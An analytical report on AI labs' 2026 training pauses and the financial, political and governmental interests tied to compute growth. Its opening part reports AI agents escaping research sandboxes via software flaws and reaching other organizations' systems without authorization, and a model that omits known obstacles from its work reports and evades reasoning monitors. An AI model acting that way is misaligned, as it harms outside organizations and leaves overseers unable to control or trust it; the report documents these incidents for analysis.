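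The pause ended well before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 on November 17. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The wider pause was probably slightly shorter than 11 days, because that count seems to start with the incident, when OpenAI had stopped only one training run. Customers probably kept their access throughout, since OpenAI described the work it resumed as internal.

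Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in some cases, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's settings. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed with internet access blocked. It set the conditions for ending the pause, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

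The public didn't learn that training had resumed until October 23, three weeks after it did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research had reported finding several other weaknesses in a separate review of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. If rival labs had agreed to pause for only as long as OpenAI did, they couldn't have told from its public statements when it started again.

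### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorized or at telling them what work it had done. OpenAI continued to sell the older GPT-6 Astra and offered a smaller new-generation model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

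OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Mynavi News reports that by the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a lower launch price, had overtaken it on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's revenue stall is the best evidence from 2026 of what withholding a model might cost. Its revenue run rate stopped growing at the end of September, around seven weeks before GPT-6.2 went on sale, so that model's weak start can't explain the whole stall. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed, because OpenAI spent those weeks selling a model that its competitors were overtaking. If the shortfall grew steadily from zero to $1 billion a month by the end of November, OpenAI lost about $1 billion of revenue, or less than 1% of the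 money on its balance sheet. At most part of that loss would be due to the withheld model, and possibly none, since GPT-6.1 Astra might not have sold well either.

Any effect on fundraising could have been much larger. Between late September and mid-November, OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking by $150 billion. It had also postponed its listing during that time, and its growth had stalled, so it is unclear how much of the reduction investors would attribute to the withheld model or the pauses.

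It is also unclear whether the delay fixed the problem. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behavior but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Reporting was one of the two weaknesses OpenAI had cited for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading systems that monitor a model's written reasoning. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, so it may still be an improvement on the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It was also the first model OpenAI released that the company rated as high-risk for AI self-improvement.

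### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic said in an August 31, 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cybersecurity tests involving outside organizations. It had also paused for several weeks some higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices tasks. As in OpenAI's case, the pauses followed tests in which the company's models had reached other organizations' systems.

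Anthropic kept selling Claude and doing other training. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, and it launched Opus 5.5 on September 22. Growth was slower than in the previous quarter, which thezvi blames on unpopular models and strong competition. Those could explain the slowdown without the pause. Anthropic paused only certain training environments, so it could presumably move most of the chips to other training.

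### How much the pauses cost

The table shows what each lab stopped and what it continued to do.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models due for release | Two weeks | Sales and smaller training runs |
| OpenAI, August | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | Sales and smaller training runs |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | Up to 11 days | Sales and work on less capable models |
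| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of one model | Permanent; its successor came out nearly two months later | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Sales and other training |

OpenAI could easily afford its two training pauses. Its costs were about $20.9 billion in the third quarter, or $227 million a day. If it had wasted every dollar it spent during both pauses, it would have lost about $5.7 billion, roughly 4% of the money on its balance sheet. The actual loss was much smaller, because most of that spending also supported work that continued during the pauses. Its quarterly revenue still rose by nearly half.

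There is no sign that any supplier changed its terms because of the pauses, or that either lab asked for a change. Neither lab gave up capacity, and suppliers kept building more. In November, after both of OpenAI's pauses, Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI.

The labs also had unusually strong reasons to stop. Their models had broken into other companies' systems, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits or new regulation, so P was high, while G was small for a two-week pause. A lab with only an ambiguous test result might not stop as readily. The pledges seem to have mattered less than these incidents, although OpenAI's framework influenced how it handled Astra.

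These pauses are good evidence against the strongest form of the lock-in claim, that fixed bills force a lab to keep every training run going. But they are weak evidence about a pause of many months, because the labs could serve customers with their existing models and catch up on delayed work soon afterwards. OpenAI's growth stalled within two months of its decision to withhold a single model, and it would probably have lost customers too if the gap had been longer.

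The bills were also smaller in 2026 than they will be later. From late 2027, Anthropic's committed payments will average about three times what it was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's contract with Oracle starts in 2027. At the contract's average rate, OpenAI would owe Oracle about $2.3 billion during a two-week pause and $30 billion during a six-month one, although it could still use the chips to serve customers.

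## Suppliers, lenders and shareholders with a stake in growth

Oracle, CoreWeave and other suppliers lost little when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, because both labs kept paying for capacity. A slowdown long enough to reduce those payments would hurt suppliers, landlords and lenders that have spent or borrowed money expecting growth. They would have good reason to oppose it, although some would gain if the industry built less.

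### Oracle

Oracle probably has the most to lose. OpenAI may account for up to 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog, but neither company has published the share. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, searched Oracle's filings and both companies' statements for the figure. The closest it found was a June 2025 filing in which Oracle said one unnamed customer would bring in more than $30 billion a year, starting in Oracle's 2028 financial year.

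OpenAI's contract, worth about $60 billion a year, would provide more than a quarter of the $225 billion in revenue that Oracle (2026) is aiming for in its 2030 financial year.

Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the capacity. In the year to May 2026, its operations generated $32.0 billion in cash, and it spent $55.7 billion on data centers and equipment. Its borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion. About 70% of that debt falls due after May 2031, some not until 2066, while OpenAI's contract runs for about five years from 2027.

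In July, the ratings agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest rating that still counts as investment grade. Moody's and Fitch rate it one notch higher, according to Protos' *Nvidia’s bad news is even worse for Oracle*. Many funds are not allowed to hold bonds rated below investment grade, known as junk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* that Oracle has $117 billion of bonds in the main index of US corporate debt, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon. Ford had about $36 billion when it fell to junk in 2020, in one of the largest such downgrades until then.

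S&P admits that Oracle's finances don't meet the investment-grade standard today. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) quotes S&P's analysts as saying they kept the rating because Oracle should be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five of their contracts". For OpenAI's contract, those years are roughly 2029 to 2031. If a slowdown left OpenAI unable to pay in full by then, Oracle would lose much of the cash its lenders are counting on.

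Lenders already charge Oracle more for this risk. It sold bonds due in 2029 at a yield of 4.6% in February and 7% in November. Part of the increase came from a general rise in interest rates, but Oracle's premium over US government debt also grew from 0.95 to 2.40 percentage points. Higher rates alone wouldn't ruin the company, because only about $40 billion of the debt it had in May falls due by May 2031. Refinancing all of that at one extra percentage point would cost about $0.4 billion a year. Losing OpenAI's $60 billion a year would do far more damage.

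### CoreWeave and other neoclouds

CoreWeave depends less on OpenAI than Oracle does, but it is less able to absorb a setback. OpenAI's contracts make up at most 17% of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog. The company's total exposure may be larger because, as The Irish Times points out, some of the capacity it rents to Microsoft could serve OpenAI.

In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had operating income of $207 million and paid $846 million in interest on about $47 billion of debt, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). If OpenAI provided 17% of CoreWeave's revenue that quarter, losing those payments would have cost CoreWeave about $620 million, three times its operating income.

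CoreWeave could probably have replaced OpenAI quickly in late 2026. Rental prices for its older Nvidia chips rose 30–50% in one quarter, and its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said waiting buyers would take all its capacity. It would struggle in a glut. The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits if the shares fall, puts CoreWeave's pre-tax return on invested capital at only 2–3%, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). CoreWeave pays roughly 7% on its debt. Its return should improve as it rents out its recently bought chips, but only if customers keep paying.

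Nscale and Lambda each have a deal with Anthropic worth more than $40 billion, so one customer could decide whether they survive.

### Landlords and their lenders

In November 2025, an analysis in The Irish Times estimated that almost $100 billion of debt depended on OpenAI. OpenAI itself owed little of it. A senior OpenAI executive described the strategy as "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?" SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion, and Blue Owl, Crusoe and similar companies had borrowed about $28 billion. Banks were also arranging $38 billion for sites that the developer Vantage was building for Oracle in Texas and Wisconsin.

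Many of the building loans depend on Oracle's rent. Blue Owl, for example, borrowed $18 billion from a group of mostly Japanese banks for a site in New Mexico that Oracle leases for OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent, so Oracle's shareholders would take the first losses, and the banks should lose money only if Oracle failed too.

Bond investors have become more cautious about the whole industry. In September 2026, bonds from AI-related companies paid about 1.15 percentage points more than US government debt, compared with 0.78 for investment-grade bonds generally, according to *Oracle Anleihe* (2026). Some funds were close to the limit on how much they may lend to a single company.

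### SoftBank, chipmakers and Anthropic's shareholders

SoftBank is exposed mainly to OpenAI's valuation. By early 2026 it had committed $64.6 billion to OpenAI for a stake of about 13%, and in March it took out a one-year, $40 billion bridge loan largely to fund the latest investment. At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, the stake would be worth about $160 billion before dilution, so SoftBank could absorb a large fall in its value. But it can't easily sell shares in a private company to repay a loan. A slowdown that made OpenAI delay its listing again could therefore hurt SoftBank even if OpenAI paid every supplier on time.

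Chipmakers usually get paid when they deliver, so apart from the guarantees and investments described earlier, a slowdown would mostly cost them future sales. Of OpenAI's three large chip deals, only AMD's, for six gigawatts, is known to be binding. The Nvidia and Broadcom deals cover 20 gigawatts, and at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, they could be worth $600 billion in sales that may never happen.

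Investors paid $81 billion for shares in Anthropic's November listing. The shares briefly fell below the offer price, then rose to 45% above it by December 3, Hindustan Times reports. The shares sold in the listing were then worth about $36 billion more than investors had paid, presumably largely because investors expected fast growth.

These shareholders have limited power to stop a pause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose a majority of the board. Delaware law lets investors with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to weigh its public purpose against profit. Investors could use that right whether they think Anthropic is moving too fast or too slowly. A falling share price would still put pressure on Anthropic by reducing the value of employees' shares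 and making it more expensive to raise money.

In early December, Anthropic announced that it was delaying a new model. Sky News Arabia's *تقرير عن OpenAI يضغط على أسهم التكنولوجيا* lists the delay among the reasons for caution in the industry that week. If the announcement came before December 3, Anthropic's shareholders took it calmly.

### How one missed payment could spread

Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips, borrowing $7 billion of the price, and rents them to a lab for $3 billion a year. After $0.5 billion of running costs, it has $2.5 billion to make $2 billion of loan payments. Lenders usually set a minimum for this ratio:

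coverage ratio = cash available for loan payments / loan payments due

The neocloud's ratio is 1.25. If the lab pays only half its rent, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the neocloud breaches its loan terms. The lenders can then refuse further loans, take control of the neocloud's cash or demand full repayment.

Two years into the loan, the neocloud might still owe $5 billion. If the lenders sold the chips then for $6 billion, they would recover the full debt and the neocloud's owners would receive the remaining $1 billion. If the chips sold for $3.5 billion, the owners would be left with nothing and the lenders would lose $1.5 billion.

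The lower price can also hurt neoclouds whose customers are still paying. Their chips would be worth less as collateral, so they might be unable to refinance and might have to sell chips too. In *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why such sales bring low prices when a whole industry is in trouble. The companies that could make the best use of specialized equipment are usually competitors, which are short of money at the same time.

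Several things can stop the chain. Lenders may waive a breach. The Financial Times reported that CoreWeave's lenders did so on a $7.6 billion loan led by Blackstone. When chips are scarce, the neocloud can rent them to someone else before it misses a payment. A company with other businesses can use their income to cover the shortfall for a while. Oracle, for example, brought in $19.8 billion of revenue from software support in its 2026 financial year, over four times its interest bill.

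The damage from one lab's failure in late 2026 would probably have been limited. An industry-wide slowdown would be more dangerous because it would reduce many customers' payments and the resale price of chips at the same time.

### The sell-off of December 4

The Wall Street Journal reported late on December 3, 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. The next day's share price falls give a rough idea of which companies investors considered most exposed. The table uses closing prices from *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*, except for SoftBank, whose fall in Tokyo comes from Infobae.

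| Company | Fall in share price | OpenAI's share of backlog, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 17.7% | – |
| CoreWeave | 12.2% | 17% |
| Oracle | 9.4% | 45% |
| AMD | 8.0% | – |
| Nvidia | 7.8% | – |
| Broadcom | 7.8% | – |
| SoftBank | 7% | – |
| Microsoft | 3.7% | 37% |
| Amazon | 1.7% | 24% |

The memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell more than 6%, and South Korea's main share index lost 5.2%, according to NDTV Profit.

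CoreWeave's shares fell further than Oracle's although OpenAI makes up less of its backlog. Debt explains much of this. When a business loses value, its shareholders bear the loss before its lenders do, so the same loss causes a larger percentage fall in the shares of a company with more debt. A rough correction is:

fall in business value = loss in share value / (share value + debt)

Oracle has about 3.1 billion shares, judging by its reported earnings and its November share sale. Its shareholders lost about $31 billion that day, or 7% of the combined value of its shares and debt. CoreWeave's shareholders lost about $3.6 billion, or 5% of the combined value of CoreWeave's shares and debt. Oracle's larger percentage loss fits its greater dependence on OpenAI. The calculation assumes that neither company's debt lost value.

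The falls can't all be due to OpenAI, because Nvidia had its own bad news. Nvidia was expected to file its quarterly report late, and senators had questioned its chief executive the day before about chips smuggled into China, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% on Report of Delayed SEC Filing*. Doubts about Nvidia could have pulled down other AI shares too.

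These shares also move a lot in ordinary weeks. CoreWeave's fell about 42% in the month before its November results, then rose nearly 20% in one morning. Oracle's investors had also lost money before the report. They paid $116 a share in November's sale, and the price fell to $101.17 within weeks, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026). It closed at $97.52 on December 4.

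For some investors, the news was also worse than a 20% miss. According to Infobae, OpenAI had told its investors in October to expect a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, 40% above its November level.

A deliberate slowdown could affect share prices differently. If one lab paused, its customers might move to a rival that uses the same suppliers. If every lab paused, suppliers couldn't make up the loss that way, and their shares might fall much further. The sell-off is good evidence that suppliers' shareholders care about the labs' growth, but it can't show how much they would lose if a lab halted a training run, which needn't reduce the lab's revenue or its payments.

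### Why a few large losers can organize

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a larger group whose members each have little at stake. A campaign helps everyone on its side, including those who don't pay for it, so most people would rather let others pay. But one member will pay for the whole campaign if:

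s × V > C

V is what the campaign is worth to the group, s is that member's share, and C is the cost.

Suppose a long slowdown would cost five suppliers $100 billion in total, and a $200 million campaign would make it two percentage points less likely. The campaign is worth $2 billion to the suppliers, or $400 million each, so any one of them would gain by paying for all of it. Now suppose the same slowdown would make AI safer, which would be worth $300 billion to 300 million people. Preventing the two-point drop would be worth $6 billion to them in total but only $20 each. Although they have three times as much at stake as the suppliers, no single person has a reason to pay for an opposing campaign.

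A rich donor can overcome this problem. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation valued at about $665 million, and in 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training.

Research on a US climate bill suggests that companies can lobby successfully against policies that would hurt them. The bill, which would have limited carbon emissions, failed in 2010. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), by Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, estimates that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for and against it, and that this lowered its chance of passing by 13 percentage points. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

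Gregory Unruh's *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000) describes how such interests build up. Power companies built more capacity, which made electricity cheaper and encouraged people to use more of it, and regulators then approved more building. Unions, trade associations, lenders and government agencies came to depend on the system and defended it. Unruh called the combination a techno-institutional complex.

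AI data centers have gained many of the same supporters in a few years. But unlike a coal plant shut down to cut emissions, a data center can keep earning money by serving customers when a lab stops training. Chips also wear out or become outdated in years rather than decades, so AI companies have to renew much of their investment more often. They can choose to build less each time, unless they have already signed a contract for the next generation of chips.

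### Lobbying and election money

Several well-funded groups have entered American politics over AI. The sums below come from 2025 and early 2026, so spending by the November 2026 elections was probably higher.

| Group | Money | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Reported raising $125 million in 2025 | Wants one national AI law instead of separate state laws |
| Meta's political committees | $65 million for state elections | Back candidates friendly to the AI industry |
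| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic | Supports AI safety rules and opposes blocking state laws without a strong national one |

Leading the Future's main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Companies also lobby the federal government directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying, Nvidia about $5 million and Meta about $26 million.

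These groups were formed to fight over regulation, and a company can oppose regulation without opposing a slowdown. A state law requiring safety reports, for example, needn't stop a training run or reduce anyone's compute. A lab can also support regulation while expanding as fast as it can.

General business interests explain AI companies' political spending better than lock-in from compute contracts does. If the contracts were driving it, the companies with the largest commitments should be spending the most to prevent new rules. But Anthropic, which has the largest known commitments of any lab, funds the side that wants more regulation. Meta is one of the biggest spenders, even though it owns much of its hardware and so has less to fear from fixed payments. Nvidia's lobbying has largely concerned limits on selling chips to China.

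Industry money hasn't always determined policy, either. Several large technology companies supported a measure that would have blocked states from regulating AI, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

This is only weak evidence about how suppliers would respond to a real slowdown, because Congress has never come close to ordering one. Suppliers could afford a much larger campaign. Oracle's shareholders lost about 250 times as much on December 4 as Leading the Future raised in 2025.

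Each group's resistance would depend on what the labs stopped. Oracle receives the same fee whether OpenAI uses its chips to train models or serve customers, so it has little direct reason to oppose halting a training run or capping research. Anthropic's shareholders and SoftBank would lose more if a lab withheld a model and its revenue fell. Chipmakers, landlords and builders would lose most if the labs stopped adding capacity.

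### Building unions

American construction unions have mostly supported data centers because they create a lot of work. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions, has promoted the projects. In January 2026, Microsoft agreed to work with the federation to expand apprenticeships.

These unions can support both construction and AI regulation. The AFL-CIO, the larger labor federation to which they belong, has campaigned for rules on how employers use AI and against a federal ban on state AI laws. A pause in training wouldn't hurt building workers if construction continued, but they would lose work if the labs capped their total compute. Most of the jobs at a data center end when the building is finished, so these workers need a steady supply of new projects.

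Their support matters because they can bring local members to a planning meeting and appeal to Democrats who might otherwise side with opponents of data centers.

### Lenders and suppliers who might welcome slower growth

Lenders worry about Oracle's spending, and some would prefer it to spend less. S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's capital spending for the 2027 financial year from $60 billion to $95 billion and complained that it was always "playing catch up". In October, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion through its 2030 financial year, apart from refinancing, and to cut capital spending from 2029. It raised the full amount within days, and its shares fell 9%, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. Investors still bid for up to $38 billion of the bonds, nearly four times the amount on sale.

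CoreWeave has ruled out more unsecured borrowing by its parent company through 2027 at current yields. It expects customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to cover most of next year's spending. The prepayments shift some of the risk to customers, who may not want the capacity they have paid for.

Lenders who dislike new spending would probably welcome a lab's decision to sign no more contracts, since their borrowers would have less to build and there would be fewer competing chips on the market. But they would fight a decision to stop paying under existing contracts, because they still want their loans repaid.

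Suppliers that already own scarce capacity could gain if others built less. Before CoreWeave's November results, its shares had fallen partly on fears that Democratic election victories would slow data-center construction. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Brett Knoblauch of Cantor Fitzgerald argued a slowdown could help the company by making its existing capacity more valuable. His argument applies to limits on construction, but CoreWeave's capacity would become less valuable if the labs themselves wanted less compute.

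### Residents and ratepayers

Local opposition already slows the growth of compute. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, found that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data center projects in the second quarter of 2025. About three quarters of that amount was delayed rather than blocked. Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land, and few of them are trying to slow AI research.

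Their concern about bills has some basis. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest US power grid, said data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26. The grid's customers share that cost. In November 2025, Georgia voters unhappy about power prices elected two Democrats to the state's utility commission, where Republicans had held every seat.

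Oracle has finished buildings but no power for them at the New Mexico site Blue Owl financed, according to Protos. State regulators blamed a permit delay on the power developer, which had missed procedural deadlines. Doña Ana County voted to warn the project's backers, for the second time in a month, that they might be in breach of contract. Local governments can therefore hold up a project even after lenders have put money into it.

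Residents can overcome Olson's problem because a data center's harms fall mostly on the people who live nearby. Someone who expects noise outside their house and a higher electricity bill has more reason to attend a meeting than someone worried about a small chance of a global disaster. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental and community groups called for a national moratorium on new data centers, and Senator Bernie Sanders backed the idea.

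Protecting ratepayers can make it more expensive to stop. Ohio's utility regulator ruled in July 2025 that large new data centers served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The rule makes households less likely to pay for power lines that a data center no longer needs, but it commits the data center's operator to another take-or-pay contract.

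## Governments as partners, hosts and possible guarantors

Governments regulate AI labs, but some also invest in them, supply them with land and power, or build diplomatic agreements around their projects. These governments could lose money or prestige if the labs stopped growing, so they may hesitate to order a slowdown. The United Arab Emirates has tied itself especially closely to OpenAI's growth. The American government has less of its own money at risk, and President Trump says he opposes a slowdown because of competition with China.

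### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster of AI chips near Abu Dhabi, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, is building the cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cluster's cost at $30 billion.

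The project was part of a bargain between the two governments. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for access to Nvidia's chips. According to a May 2025 White House fact sheet, the UAE would also build or finance American data centers at least as large as those it built at home. Matching even the first phase would be a major investment, at about $45 billion per gigawatt.

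The Emirati state has since become involved in several parts of OpenAI's business. The Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX was one of Stargate's original backers, and a group of Emirati investors joined OpenAI's latest funding round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The state oil company, ADNOC, agreed in November 2026 to use OpenAI's software to plan production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

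State-backed companies are also building power plants that could supply the campus. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers do today, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The new plants include a $6.1 billion solar and battery project and a $980 million gas plant intended specifically for data centers. If OpenAI left, the plants could still supply homes and factories, so the state could recover much of their cost. G42 might be able to use the chips itself or rent them to another lab, if American export licenses allowed it.

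Only the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE is close to completion. A contractor had put up the building structures by February 2026, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that in May the Emirati ambassador to Washington said the first chips had arrived in the country and the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". In late October, it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and everything beyond it was still only planned.

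Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. By September, officials were considering replacing the planned single campus with a network of smaller sites, some underground, with their own air defenses. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the chips would cost more and make the sites less suitable for large training runs, which work best when chips are close together. The government is willing to spend more on a project that has become riskier, which suggests it would not readily accept a slowdown.

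### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans in November 2025 for a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's xAI. It aims to have about six gigawatts of capacity by 2034. In February 2026, Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, and Nairametrics reports that the stake should convert into shares in SpaceX after its merger with xAI.

As a SpaceX shareholder, Humain would benefit slightly if Anthropic kept renting SpaceX's compute, even though Humain has no known contract with Anthropic.

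Both Gulf states need American permission to buy advanced chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Those chips would use less than 100 megawatts, so neither company could equip a gigawatt of data centers without further approval. The United States can therefore slow these projects by withholding licenses.

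### OpenAI's projects in Norway, Britain and India

The OpenAI for Countries program helps governments and local companies develop data centers and adopt OpenAI's products. Its European projects have shrunk or stalled.

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 with the neocloud Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker. They planned a site near Narvik with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and an initial capacity of 230 megawatts, later rising to 520, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. OpenAI was to take about half the initial capacity, but it never reached an agreement with Nscale. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 chips there instead. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI will use the site through its existing $250 billion contract with Microsoft.

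Construction in Norway continued without a direct contract from OpenAI. By September, Nscale's builder had contracts for three buildings with 100 megawatts of capacity, due for completion in 2027 (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). OpenAI avoided signing another compute contract, but it still owes Microsoft whatever minimum their existing contract sets.

Stargate UK never reached that stage. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips, and perhaps 31,000 later. Even the larger number would need less than 100 megawatts. In April 2026, OpenAI paused the project, citing energy costs and regulation. It said it would go ahead when conditions allowed long-term investment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no planning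 applications or construction for new capacity at the only site the partners had named. A separate memorandum between OpenAI and the British government described its commitments as non-binding.

The British project was announced alongside the wider US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*, the £31 billion was for wider technology investment across the country, although the headline applies it to Stargate UK. The agreement is a memorandum that isn't legally binding. In December 2025, the United States suspended talks on carrying it out because of trade disputes with Britain. Some private projects have also run into trouble. Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, reports that Microsoft left a British AI data center project in October 2026 over electricity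 delays.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would be the first customer of HyperVault, Tata Consultancy Services' data center business in India. OpenAI would start with 100 megawatts and could expand to one gigawatt, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI wants to make India central to a $500 billion Stargate* (2026). In September, HyperVault announced a campus of up to one gigawatt in Hyderabad, but the announcement didn't name OpenAI as a customer.

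The Hyderabad project shows how a government can develop an interest in AI growth without investing in a lab. The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026) reports that Telangana competed with five other Indian states for the campus, which the state government says will create about 7,000 direct and indirect jobs. Politicians who have promised those jobs would be embarrassed if construction stopped. But the state's agreement with HyperVault is only a memorandum of understanding, according to Times of Oman's *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana for Rs 70,000 crore AI data centre* (2026).

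| Partnership | What the partners announced | What they have built or contracted | Known legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW for $30 billion, within a 5 GW campus | First 200 MW under construction | Intergovernmental agreement and private contracts |
| Humain and xAI | 500 MW in Saudi Arabia | $3 billion investment in xAI | Share purchase |
| Stargate Norway | 230 MW, rising to 520 MW | Contracts for 100 MW of buildings; Microsoft rents chips | No direct OpenAI contract with Nscale |
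| Stargate UK | Up to 8,000 chips, then 31,000 | Paused with no construction under way | Conditional plan |
| US–UK technology agreement | Cooperation on AI and other technology | Talks suspended in December 2025 | Non-binding memorandum |
| OpenAI and HyperVault | 100 MW, possibly rising to 1 GW | OpenAI named as first customer | Terms not public |

### The American government as promoter

When Trump launched Stargate at the White House in January 2025, he offered to use emergency powers to help the companies behind it build power plants. In July 2025, he ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them. The order covers, among others, projects that would add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million.

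These measures mostly help labs increase their total compute. They give the government little direct reason to care whether OpenAI uses a data center to train a model or serve customers.

AI investment also affects economic growth, which gives any government a political reason to encourage it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That category includes spending unrelated to AI, and much of the equipment is imported, which means it doesn't count toward GDP. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said that after allowing for imports, AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

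The direct contribution in a given year is roughly:

contribution to growth = (rise in AI investment − rise in AI imports) / GDP

Suppose AI investment rises by $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy, and $200 billion of the increase pays for imported equipment. The increase directly adds 0.33 percentage points to GDP growth. Without subtracting imports, the figure would be a full point. If investment stays at the new level the following year, the contribution falls to zero. A government that relies on AI investment for growth therefore needs that investment to keep rising. Capping total compute would end that growth, while halting a training run would barely affect it.

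Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI. In September 2026, after Altman and Amodei backed slower development, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He was already promoting rapid AI development in January 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic had signed most of their large contracts, so his policy would probably be much the same without them.

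### The backstop dispute

In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for borrowing for AI data centers. She said a guarantee would lower interest costs and let companies borrow a larger share of a project's price. Critics accused OpenAI of asking taxpayers to take on its financial risk.

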